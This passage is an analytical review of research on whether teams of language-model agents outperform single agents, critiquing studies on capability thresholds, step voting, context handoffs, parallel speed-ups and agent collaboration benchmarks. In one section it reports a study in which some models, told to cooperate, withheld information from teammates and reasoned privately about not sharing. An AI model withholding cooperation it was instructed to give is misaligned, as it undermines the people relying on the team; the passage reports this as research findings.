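B = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17.

The threshold is therefore 0.17 standard deviations above the average baseline, which Kim and colleagues convert to a solo score of about 45%. The bracket is +0.276 for a baseline one standard deviation below average and −0.196 for a baseline one standard deviation above.

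This calculation changes only the number of agents. Replacing a single agent with a team also changes other predictors in the formula, such as coordination overhead, so the bracket is only part of the predicted effect of using a team. The number of agents, N, is one for the single agent and three or four for the teams, so it mostly separates single agents from teams.

A smaller experiment did vary team size, up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best in teams of seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher solo baseline, and its debate teams performed best at a smaller size, which is consistent with this view.

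Kim and colleagues tested the threshold on the two coding benchmarks, where it correctly predicted in 94% of cases whether coordination would help. The full regression picked the best architecture for 87% of the configurations it was not fitted on, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a rule that uses only the model's capability.

Kim and colleagues have changed their interpretation since the first version of their study. In a January 2026 summary of the 180-configuration study, they wrote that smarter models "accelerate" the need for multi-agent systems when the architecture is right. The journal title suggests nearly the opposite. When the number of benchmarks rose from four to six, the share of variation in held-out scores that their regression explained fell from 51% to 37%, and the regression no longer showed accelerating returns to model intelligence. In the journal abstract,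 they call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

### How firm is 45%?

The weight for the number of agents, 0.040, is not statistically significant (95% interval −0.074 to 0.155). Dividing both ends of the interval by 0.236 puts the threshold between 0.31 standard deviations below the average baseline and 0.66 above it. If a standard deviation is about 20 points, the threshold is between roughly 35% and 55%. This range does not account for uncertainty in the 0.236.

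If the true weight were zero, the threshold would lie exactly at the average single-agent score, which is 45.5% across the six benchmarks. The data therefore can't show whether teams generally stop helping at 45% or just help less on benchmarks that are easier than the set's average.

The baseline also adds little to the accuracy of the regression. Kim and colleagues built the regression up in steps and measured how much of the variation in held-out scores it explained at each step (the cross-validated R²).

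| Predictors | Parameters | Cross-validated R² |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, tools and number of agents | 4 | 0.360 |
| Plus measures of coordination | 10 | 0.363 |
| Plus solo baseline | 11 | 0.358 |
| Plus interactions, including BN | 20 | 0.373 |

Adding sixteen parameters raises R² by 0.013, and adding the solo baseline alone lowers it slightly. The full model has the worst AIC, a standard measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, although Kim and colleagues describe that model as the best.

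When Kim and colleagues replaced the Intelligence Index with each model's average solo score over the six benchmarks, R² rose from 0.373 to 0.413. This supports the claim that models with higher solo scores make higher-scoring teams, though a fifth of the configurations are single agents, whose scores are part of that average.

Another problem is that Kim and colleagues report each coordination measure (overhead, message density, redundancy, efficiency and error amplification) as one value per architecture. If the regression uses those values, they can do little more than label the architecture. Together with the number of agents, they make six variables that describe only five architectures, and no regression can separate the effects of all six. The effect of the number of agents, which supplies the 0.040, would be one of those it couldn't isolate.

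### What survives the robustness checks

Configurations on the same benchmark share tasks, so 260 configurations provide less evidence than 260 separate experiments. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated their significance tests, treating each benchmark as a cluster. They also corrected for testing 19 predictors at once.

Capability saturation depends on the BN term, which failed both checks, with p-values of 0.105 and 0.084. Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding because the solo baseline, B, passed both, at 0.004 and 0.018. But B's positive weight means only that scores tend to be higher where solo scores are higher, which could be true even if every team added ten points to its model's score.

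One related term did pass the check for clustering, at 0.030. It multiplies the solo baseline by error amplification, a measure of how far mistakes spread through a team, so it allows a high baseline to count for more in some architectures than in others. That gives some support to the idea that solo strength and coordination interact. With only six clusters, however, tests of this kind tend to find significance too easily. (Kim and colleagues describe them as conservative.)

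### Measuring a gain against its own baseline

Part of the pattern could arise even if teams had no effect. Suppose that every team's true success rate equals its model's. If a model does well in its solo run by luck, its baseline will be too high and its team will seem to do worse, while a model that was unlucky will seem to benefit from a team. The apparent effect changes sign near the average baseline, which is where Kim and colleagues' threshold lies. With 20 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the measured success rate has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points from luck alone.

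The regression may have the same problem. In 52 of the 260 configurations, the system is a single agent, so the outcome is a solo score. Kim and colleagues don't state what baseline they used in those cases. If they used the same model's score on the same benchmark, the baseline predicts the outcome perfectly because the two are the same number. For teams, chance alone weakens the relationship. The weight on BN would then be negative, meaning that the baseline matters less when there are more agents, even if teamwork had no effect on scores.

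Some of Kim and colleagues' worked examples use one average baseline per benchmark, such as 57% for planning. If the regression does too, the single agents on each benchmark still average exactly that baseline, and the threshold depends on only six values. Other researchers may be able to check which baseline the regression used in the released code, *ybkim95/agent-scaling* (2026). Running the single agent twice, once to set the baseline and once to measure the team's gain, would avoid the problem.

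The published scores for the two coding benchmarks allow a rough estimate of how much of the pattern is noise. I fitted a straight line for each benchmark, comparing the nine listed models' solo scores with the average score of each model's four teams. On SWE-bench Verified, models that score 10 points higher alone have teams that score only 4.8 points higher on average. If teams had no effect, noise would shrink the 10-point gap to about 8.7 points, so it can't explain most of the shrinkage. On Terminal-Bench, the teams score 5.6 points higher, and noise alone would shrink the gap to about 6.4 points, so it could account for nearly all of the shrinkage.

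The lines also give each benchmark its own threshold, the solo score at which the average team does only as well as the model alone. The threshold is 46% for SWE-bench Verified, very close to Kim and colleagues' figure, but 27% for Terminal-Bench. Nine models and 20 tasks are too few to fix either number precisely, but the results give little reason to expect one threshold to hold for both benchmarks.

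The SWE-bench line would be the same if every model's teams solved 24% of the tasks the model failed alone and failed 28% of the tasks it solved alone. GPT-5 nano scored 5% alone and its teams averaged 31%, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70% alone and its teams averaged 45%.

### The 94% and the 87%

The 94% figure means that 15 of 16 predictions were correct, with one prediction for each pair of a model and a coding benchmark. The published scores reproduce this figure if coordination counts as helping when the best of the four teams beats the single agent, and if a baseline of exactly 45% counts as above the threshold. If the average of the four teams is compared with the single agent instead, 13 of the 16 predictions are correct.

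Taking the best of four teams favours coordination here, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. If the single agent and the four teams were equally good, the best team would still come out ahead about 80% of the time, and a prediction that coordination helps would look correct. The results above the threshold are more convincing, because in six of the seven pairs with a solo score of 45% or more, none of the four teams beat the single agent. By chance, this would be expected in only one or two. Lucky solo runs may have contributed, particularly where the baseline was only 45% or 50%, but four of the six baselines were 60% or higher. The coding benchmarks were also among the six that Kim and colleagues used to fit the regression that gives the threshold, so they are not an independent test of it.

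The 87% applies to new configurations on benchmarks that were already in the regression's data. For example, when the regression predicts the best architecture for GPT-5 on PlanCraft, it has usually been fitted to results from other models' teams on PlanCraft. Picking the architecture that had done best on the benchmark so far might do nearly as well, but Kim and colleagues don't report that comparison.

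They tested the regression on three newer models, using BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, but the hybrid team was best for none of them. The solo scores were a better guide. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and gained 3 points from its best team. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored 36% and 34% alone, and each gained 14 points. All three models have the same Intelligence Index, and their best teams scored between 48% and 50%. On this benchmark, the two models that were weaker alone gained more from a team, as the view predicts.

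### A test below the threshold

*AgentRadio* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tests Kim and colleagues' prediction on SWE-Atlas QnA, a benchmark with a low solo baseline. It has 124 questions about how 11 large software projects behave. To answer one, an agent usually has to build the software, run it and trace what happens across many files. An answer counts as correct only if it contains every fact on an expert-written list. Running alone on the model Opus 4.6, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code answered 32.3% of the questions correctly.

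The researchers then used four copies and added coordination in stages. In the first, one agent divided up the question, each agent answered its own part, and the system merged the answers. In the second, all four explored the software before agreeing on how to divide the question, and they reviewed each other's findings at the end. In the third, the complete AgentRadio system, they could also send and receive messages while working. A background program watches for messages and shows them to the agent between steps, so the agent doesn't have to stop working to check for them.

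| System | Opus 4.6 | Cost per question | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 32.3% | $2.96 | 29.0% | $0.42 |
| Best of six single-agent runs | 37.9% | $17.76 | 31.4% | $2.52 |
| Division of labour | 39.5% | $5.38 | 31.4% | $0.77 |
| Plus negotiation and review | 51.6% | $15.59 | 39.5% | $1.93 |
| Plus messages during work | 62.1% | $19.45 | 50.8% | $2.46 |

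The gains are too large to be luck. Most results come from one run per question, but Ren and colleagues repeated 30 questions three times with Opus 4.6. In those runs, the single agent scored between 30% and 40%, and the full system scored between 63% and 67%.

These results agree with the threshold's prediction that teams can help when the solo baseline is low. They also show that the baseline alone is a poor predictor of the size of the gain. From the same solo baseline of 32.3%, four copies of Opus 4.6 gained 7 points with division of labour and 30 with the full system. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gains were 2 and 22 points.

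The best-of-six comparison is less informative than its sixfold budget suggests. The researchers ran the single agent through the whole benchmark six times and reported the highest total. This selects the luckiest run but gives the agent no more time on any question and no way to combine findings from different runs. It therefore doesn't show how well a single agent would do with six times the budget for each answer.

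Two of Ren and colleagues' examples show where the last stage helped and where it didn't. One question concerned MinIO, a program for storing files, and required records of individual requests, which the software doesn't show by default. When agents couldn't exchange messages during work, one failed to switch the records on and another found the right setting but never mentioned it. The team then agreed that no such records existed. With messages, an agent switched them on and sent the results to the others, and the team got all 16 required facts right, up from 11. In a question about Grafana, a program for displaying data, four of the nine required facts were about things the software does not do. No agent in either version identified any of these four, and both teams got the other five right.

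Both models scored well below 45% alone, so the study doesn't test teams built on models above the threshold. Opus 4.8, a newer model, scores 57.2% on the same benchmark as a single agent, but Ren and colleagues report no AgentRadio team that uses it. If a team of four copies scored well above 57%, the threshold would not hold on this benchmark. If the team scored no higher than one copy, that would be better evidence for the threshold than any result from a weaker model.

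## The view that good organisation adds what one agent lacks

In Ren and colleagues' study, four copies of the same model gained about four times as much under one arrangement as under another. On the third view, such differences are expected because much of what limits a single agent has little to do with its model's ability. An agent working alone tries one approach at a time. Its history grows with every step, so the model has to find what matters in more and more text. A mistake at step 12 can spoil everything up to step 100. A team can search in several directions at once, give each subtask to an agent with an empty history, and check each step before building on it. Solo correctness still matters on this view, but mainly on the small subtasks given to each agent.

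### Voting at every step

Take a task of 100 steps, all of which have to be right, and a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, the model completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Now let three copies attempt each step and take the majority before moving on. Each step is then right with probability

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997,

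and the whole task succeeds with probability 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or about 97%.

The gain depends on voting early. Suppose instead that three copies each finish the whole task before voting, and the team accepts a result that two of them share. This takes the same amount of work, but the chance that at least two copies succeed is only 30%, which is lower than the chance that a single copy succeeds.

| One step, alone | 100 steps, alone | 100 steps, three votes per step |
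|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 6% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 48% |
| 99% | 37% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99.97% |

A benchmark of 50 such tasks would probably give the first two models solo scores of zero, although a team built on one succeeds 6% of the time and a team built on the other 48%. Solo success on the whole task is therefore a bad predictor of team success here, while solo success on single steps is a good one, since the last column follows from the first.

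The calculation assumes that the three copies make independent errors. Suppose instead that in a fifth of the cases where the 99% model errs, every copy makes the same mistake. Then at least 0.2% of steps fail however many copies vote, and the team completes the 100-step task at most 82% of the time.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied step-level voting to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

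In Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, each agent makes a single move. Its prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new position, which go to the next agent. Copies keep answering the same step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

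1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 99.9% and a lead of three votes, the system would choose a wrong move about once in a billion steps, so it would complete the puzzle about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, its chance would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. At this accuracy, a task a thousand times longer needs a lead of only one more vote to keep the same chance of success.

The researchers first tested several models on random single steps. They used the error rates to choose a model, set the lead and forecast the cost, so solo correctness per step was the predictor in practice as well as in theory. They chose gpt-4.1-mini over o3-mini, the most accurate model, because it could reach the same reliability for less money by using more votes. With a lead of three, it made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

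The errors were only partly independent. In two runs of gpt-4.1-mini on the same 10,000 steps, no step was wrong in both runs. But in the full run, when the researchers counted very long and badly formatted answers, the first two answers were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two that independence predicts. MAKER discards such answers as signs of confusion, which removed some of the shared errors, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

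Most tasks lack several features that made this possible. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out, and the researchers had already defined what counted as a step. The position of the disks also contains everything the next agent needs to know, so no information is lost between agents. MAKER's agents hardly collaborate in the ordinary sense, since each takes a fixed input and returns a fixed kind of output. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently in this arrangement, but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with goals of their own and no clear hierarchy.

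### Checking without a vote

A vote can fail when the copies share a mistake, but some fields have a check that doesn't depend on the model's own answers. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step and rejects an invalid proof even if every agent in the team accepts it.

Zhou (2026) built a team around this check in *Maestro*. Agents try to prove the smaller results (lemmas) that a theorem depends on. An agent that fails reports why, for example because it needed more guidance, the lemma was false, or the plan behind it was flawed. A coordinator that sees the whole proof then guides the agent, corrects the lemma or replans that branch. With Claude Opus 5, the team proved 34 of 48 theorems in a June 2026 test set, while the same model in Claude Code proved 19. Teams also beat single agents with the other three models Zhou tested, on every benchmark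 where the single agent had room to improve.

Part of a multi-agent system's success may come from the program that checks its answers. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports a system that solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A more basic agent, which alternated between writing a proof and having the proof checker Lean verify it, solved the same problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

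### What a fresh context is worth

Voting does little about errors that become more common as an agent's history grows, and the remedy for those is to start again from a short summary. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) use a deliberately simple model to work out when this is worthwhile. The attention tax is the extra failure caused by working with a long context, and the handoff tax is the extra failure caused by what a summary leaves out.

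Their example is an agent that enters transactions in a ledger, one per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. They measure failure as a loss, −log(probability of success), so that losses from separate steps can be added. The loss at each step is 0.002 plus 0.005 for every 1,000 tokens of context. A single agent therefore fails about 1% of the time on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th.

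Now suppose a fresh agent takes over after every transaction, with a summary of 300 tokens. Its context stays short, but each handoff adds a loss of 0.02. At transaction t, the single agent has 400(t − 1) − 300 more tokens in its context than the fresh agent has, which costs it an extra

0.002(t − 1) − 0.0015.

This exceeds 0.02 from the twelfth transaction onwards. By then the chain of agents has made ten handoffs that cost more than they saved, and it doesn't make up for them until transaction 22. In general, if the loss rises by λ per token, each step adds k tokens, a summary takes s tokens and a handoff costs h, the chain wins on tasks of more than

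2(h + λs)/(λk)

steps.

Handing off after every transaction is too often. On a long ledger, the best number of transactions per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), which is between four and five in the example. With 100 transactions in the model, a single agent has a 0.002% chance of success, a chain that hands off after every transaction has a 5% chance, and one that hands off after every five has a 16% chance.

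If a longer context did not make failure more likely, there would be no attention tax, and one agent would always do at least as well as the chain. Critics who argue that handoffs can only lose information assume such an agent. When a longer context does make failure more likely, the chain does better on long enough tasks if the attention tax that a fresh agent avoids over its whole stretch of work exceeds the loss from one handoff.

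Anchan and Sen compare a vote among many parallel copies of an agent with a single agent that thinks for as long as all the copies combined. The vote does better if the copies all fail together less often than the single agent would fail after unlimited thought. In one illustration, a copy fails 16% of the time and unlimited thought would reduce this to 8%, so the vote does better if fewer than about half of a copy's failures are shared by all the copies.

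### The ledger test

Anchan and Sen tested the first condition with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. A single agent entered all the transactions in one growing conversation. In the chain, each agent entered five transactions and then wrote a note for the next agent. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by an identifier, so the notes had to include the details that later agents would need.

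The researchers found that the single agent's failure rate per step rose with context length, from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. In separate trials, they measured the loss from handoffs by running the same five transactions from the full history and from a note. They used these figures to predict how often each system would succeed, then compared the predictions with actual results on 100 ledgers of each length.

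| Transactions | Single agent: predicted, observed | Chain: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46%, 50% | 61%, 69% |
| 50 | 1%, 6% | 27%, 24% |
| 100 | 0%, 0% | 7%, 11% |

Success in the table means every entry except fees was right and each note passed on the balance unchanged. The researchers left out fees because a fee is a percentage of the balance, so one early mistake makes every later fee wrong. The chain also got the final balance right more often, by 64% to 49% on the shortest ledgers and 10% to 0% on the longest.

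The single agent's failure rate on individual steps, together with the handoff trials, predicted the chain's success to within 9 percentage points. Its results on the whole task would have suggested that the model can't do the job, because it almost never completed a ledger of 50 transactions.

The test is weaker than it looks from the table. Anchan and Sen finalised the details of the analysis after all the runs had finished. They calculated a crossover at 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27, but the shortest ledger had 20, so they didn't test the lengths at which a single agent should win. The estimated handoff tax was 0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data don't establish that handoffs do any harm.

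Extra computation doesn't easily explain the chain's lead. On the shortest ledgers, the chain wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in notes. On the longest ledgers, the two wrote about the same amount, and the chain read only a tenth as much because the single agent had to reread its whole history at each step.

The gain may not have required a second agent, since one agent could write itself the same note, clear its history and carry on. Anchan and Sen make a similar point about tasks with several branches, calling the second agent "incidental" to the benefit of a fresh context. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence for dividing up the context than for adding agents.

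The attention tax also varies with the task. In a pilot with irrelevant text as padding, the same model's arithmetic was about as accurate with 63,000 tokens of context as with 107. But in the longest context, 25.5% of responses left out the answer line that the instructions required, compared with none in the shortest. A developer who checked only the arithmetic would have seen no reason to use a fresh context.

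### When the stronger model gains more

Anchan and Sen also discuss an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that bears directly on the claim that strong models have little to gain. One of its tasks hides investors' transactions in long tables of prices. An expert designed a team for this task, with separate agents for each investor and fixed code to direct them. The audit compared the team with self-consistency, which samples several answers from one model and takes the most common.

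With the expert's team, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, GPT-OSS-120B's from 26.1 to 36.1, and GPT-4o's only from 22.1 to 22.6. The model with the highest baseline gained the most, although its 57.0 is well above Kim and colleagues' threshold of 45%. For GPT-5, the team cost only 16% more to run than self-consistency. Teams from six automated frameworks gained at most 6.6 points on the task, at roughly two to five times the cost.

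The reliability table above suggests that this happens because dividing a task helps only if the model can do the pieces. A model that often fails on short pieces will still fail when it has to get many right. A low solo baseline can mean that the task was too long for a capable model or that the model couldn't do the steps, and better organisation can fix only the first problem. Results from three models on one task don't establish a general rule, but they show that a team's gain doesn't always shrink as its model improves.

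### Depth and width

A theorem by Tang and colleagues, which Anchan and Sen examine, concludes that a team's relative advantage grows with the depth and width of a task. Depth, d, is the number of steps in a row. Width, w, is the number of things that have to go right within each step. If each goes right with probability u, a step succeeds with probability σ = uʷ, and a single agent completes the task with probability σᵈ. In the team, N agents attempt each step, and a selector picks a right answer with probability r whenever there is one. The team succeeds with probability

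[r(1 − (1 − σ)ᴺ)]ᵈ.

If a single agent gets each step right with probability σ = 0.9, a team of three with a perfect selector gets 99.9% of steps right. The team succeeds 1.11 times as often as the single agent on one step, 2.8 times as often on ten and 185 times as often on fifty (95% against 0.5%). Width increases the team's advantage by making each step harder. If a step requires five things to go right, each with a 90% chance, σ falls to 0.59 and the team succeeds 1.58 times as often on one step.

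The theorem ignores the resources that extra attempts use, and it assumes that attempts are independent and that no agent hands anything to another. Anchan and Sen therefore read it as a result about repeated attempts that shows little about dividing up work. The result also depends heavily on the selector. If the selector picks the right answer 90% of the time, the team gets 89.9% of steps right, slightly fewer than the single agent, and falls further behind with each additional step.

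### How much faster a team can be

Companies promoted early multi-agent products partly for their ability to search in parallel. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sent several others to investigate different parts of a question at the same time. Anthropic estimated that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many.

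Computer engineers have studied a similar trade-off for decades, because dividing a program among many machines also costs something. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, apply this theory to agents. They start from Amdahl's law. Suppose a job takes one hour alone, and a share p of the work can be split evenly among n agents. The job then takes (1 − p) + p/n hours, so the speed-up is

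1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 80% of a one-hour task can be done in parallel, four agents need at least 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 hours, so they are at most 2.5 times as fast as one. Even an unlimited number of agents could be at most five times as fast, because the other 20% still takes 0.2 hours. Under the law, no speed-up is possible for the diorite wall. Financial research, where Kim and colleagues' teams gained most, is easier to divide among agents.

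In the paper's preprint, Mieczkowski and colleagues report experiments with teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had 20 programming subtasks, such as writing functions for a mathematics library. The most parallel version had 18 independent subtasks, while the most serial version had 16 that depended on one another.

When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, teams sped up most on parallel work and hardly at all on serial work, as the law predicts. The typical speed-up on the most parallel work was 2.19 times, which was still below the theoretical limit. On serial work, teams used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent to finish 1.13 times as fast.

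Teams that chose their own subtasks did much worse than teams with assigned work. Their median speed-up was 0.88, compared with 1.36, so they typically took longer than one agent. Their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4. Agents wrote to the same file at the same time, replaced each other's finished work, or started on a function before the functions it depended on existed. The one advantage of free choice was that quick agents could take over work from slow ones, which reduced the time spent waiting for the slowest member.

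These results clearly support the third view, because teams of the same models were faster or slower than a single agent depending on how the work was given to them. But a faster team does not necessarily solve any task that a single agent would fail. The researchers also knew in advance which subtasks depended on others. An orchestrator on a real project would have to work that out, and could get it wrong.

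### One model, three organisations

In a test on research mathematics, the way agents were organised affected how many problems they solved. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a field called Agent Management Science, which borrows hypotheses from research on human organisations. One of these is groupthink, in which agents that collaborate tend to settle on the same idea too early and may keep refining it even if it is bad.

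Their prover first explores alternatives to the obvious line of reasoning, and then a team checks each promising answer. The researchers tested it on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level problems, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol throughout. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and the prover solved 78%.

These percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems, so each improvement is five problems. If each system attempted each problem once, neither improvement would be statistically significant by itself, even if the better system had solved everything the other did. The full difference between 8 and 18 is more convincing, because it would pass the usual 5% test no matter how the solved problems overlapped.

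The 43-point gain shouldn't be expected across the whole of ArXivMath, because independent agents would solve more of the easier problems and leave less for a better organisation to add. If the researchers chose the 23 problems because earlier runs had failed on them, luck would raise all three scores alike. But if they chose them based on the independent agents' own failures, those agents' 35% would be too low.

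Exploring alternatives and checking answers both take extra model calls, so the most informative comparison would give the independent agents the same number of calls and the same final check as the organised system.

Lattimer and colleagues also compared structures while keeping the number of agents fixed. On a set of tasks called ProgramLab, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure scored up to 13 points higher, but which one was better depended on the task.

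## The view that collaboration is a separate ability

The agents in every team in the previous section passed work to each other, and usually a developer had decided what to pass and when. According to the fourth view, agents that must arrange this themselves need an ability that solo tests don't measure. An agent has to work out what its partner doesn't know, describe it in terms the partner will interpret the same way, and do what it promised. A model could be excellent at programming but poor at all of this.

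The view is most plausible when each agent has only part of the information needed. No agent can then answer alone, so a failure to communicate can make the team fail however able the model is. If every agent sees the whole question, the team can always do as well as a single agent by returning one member's answer.

### Half a map each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on mazes. Each maze is a six-by-six grid in which about 30% of the cells are walls, and a typical solution takes seven to nine steps. In one condition, a single agent sees the complete map. In another, a single agent gets two copies of the map, each with about half the cells hidden, that together show every cell. In the paired condition, two copies of the model get one incomplete map each and have to talk to each other. An agent that ignored its partner would see every cell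 along a given eight-step route less than 1% of the time.

The collaboration gap is the difference in performance between one agent with two incomplete maps and two agents with one each. The two agents move one step at a time, only when both agree, and their conversation ends after 50 turns. They can use any format to communicate. Another model then extracts the agreed route, and a program checks it under many coordinate systems so that the pair doesn't lose marks for unusual notation.

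The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left at the end. If the shortest route is eight steps and the pair stops two steps short, it scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. A pair that finishes further from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

About half the models scored close to 1 alone with the complete map. About a third did significantly worse with two incomplete maps, and nearly all did significantly worse in pairs. Distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones, dropped most. GPT-5-nano fell far below GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite far below Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 was nearly an exception. Its few failures on the standard mazes were grading errors, and its score barely dropped in pairs on 8×8 and 10×10 grids, where the other models tested in pairs dropped considerably.

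Some failures came from miscommunication rather than trouble finding a route. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one wrote coordinates with the row first and the other with the column first. Neither noticed the mismatch, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order.

The opening message strongly affected the score. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. In its openings, o3 defined a coordinate system, confirmed the starting position and asked for the missing cells, while GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols meant. When o3 spoke second, it partly copied its partner's style and no longer tried to piece together the whole map.

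Davidson and colleagues turned this into a method they call relay inference. A strong model works with a weak one for the first few turns, and then a copy of the weak model replaces it. Pairs of GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored substantially higher when o3 wrote just the opening message. o3 had seen only its own half of the map when it wrote that message, so it couldn't have revealed the route. They also tried the reverse order, in which two weak models start and o3 takes over. The later o3 joined, the less it helped.

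The relay is good evidence for the fourth view, because it improved the result without making the weak model better at mazes. It also suggests that part of the missing ability is easy to supply. A developer who controls both agents could specify the coordinate system in their instructions, which the researchers deliberately did not do.

The solo and paired scores aren't fully comparable, because a single agent writes out a whole route and can then review it, while a pair commits to each move as it goes. Committing to each move could lower scores even without a partner, since an agent that gets each of eight moves right 97% of the time completes only 78% of routes. Researchers could measure how much of the gap comes from this procedure by giving a single agent both incomplete maps and making it commit to one move at a time. Also, some pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 split up to explore separately,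 and the grading program couldn't follow them.

Solo ability may still matter, since larger models and reasoning models generally did better in pairs too. Half the models scored near the maximum when working alone, so solo scores on these mazes could hardly separate good collaborators from bad ones. Solo scores on harder mazes might separate them better.

### Helping at no cost

The paired agents in the maze task had the same goal but failed to understand each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) examines whether agents help each other when they can easily understand each other and lose nothing by helping.

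Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. They start with 100 pieces of information divided among them, and each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes. Sending costs nothing, and the sender keeps its copy. The agents are told to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue, although an agent's own revenue comes only from the tasks it submits.

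The best policy is to request everything missing, send everything requested and submit at once. Each task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204, which the researchers used as the optimum.

Two further conditions each automate half of the exchange. In the first, which Yadav and colleagues treat as a test of competence, a program grants every request, so the agents only have to request the right pieces and submit their tasks. In the second, which they treat as a test of cooperation, a program makes all the requests, so the agents only have to send pieces and submit their tasks.

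| Model | Ordinary game | Requests granted automatically (competence) | Requests made automatically (cooperation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 25.6% | 86.4% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
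| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 14.4% | 30.1% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. In the ordinary game, o3 reached 17% of the optimum, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across the eight models, results had a correlation of only 0.16 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

Eight models are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to +0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong positive or a strong negative correlation. Also, the ratings measure which answers people prefer in conversation rather than solo correctness on the team's task.

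The competence column is closer to solo skill on this task. It correlates with results in the ordinary game at about 0.5, and the cooperation column correlates with them at about 0.6, but the two columns correlate with each other at −0.2. This pattern fits the idea of two separate abilities better than the comparison with chat ratings does, though these correlations come from the same eight models and are just as imprecise.

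The cooperation column also probably doesn't measure only willingness to help. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests. The program requests each missing piece from every listed holder in every round, so the agents may have failed to keep up. The evidence of withholding is stronger for GPT-5 mini, which answered only 45% of requests in the ordinary game.

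Yadav and colleagues also analysed 8,807 passages of the agents' private reasoning and found explicit decisions not to share, though they acknowledge that such reasoning may justify a choice rather than produce it. Different models needed different remedies. Adding a sentence that spelled out the best policy roughly doubled the results of models that played badly, while a 10% bonus for each piece sent helped those that shared too little. If such small changes can double a team's score, the score reflects the set-up as much as a fixed ability of the model.

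### Two programmers and one program

Software developers need to collaborate when their changes affect the same code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of collaboration with 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each task consists of two compatible features that usually require changes to overlapping code. Either a single agent builds both features, or two copies of it build one each on separate machines. The copies can exchange messages but can't see each other's code. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

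Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the solo rate. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, which gave a pair twice the solo allowance, so extra computation can't explain the solo agent's lead.

The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. It was small on the hardest tasks because even the solo agent rarely succeeded at them. The small gap on the easiest tasks is more informative, because the gap would have been largest there if working in pairs simply halved the success rate. The agents evidently could coordinate when the programming was easy.

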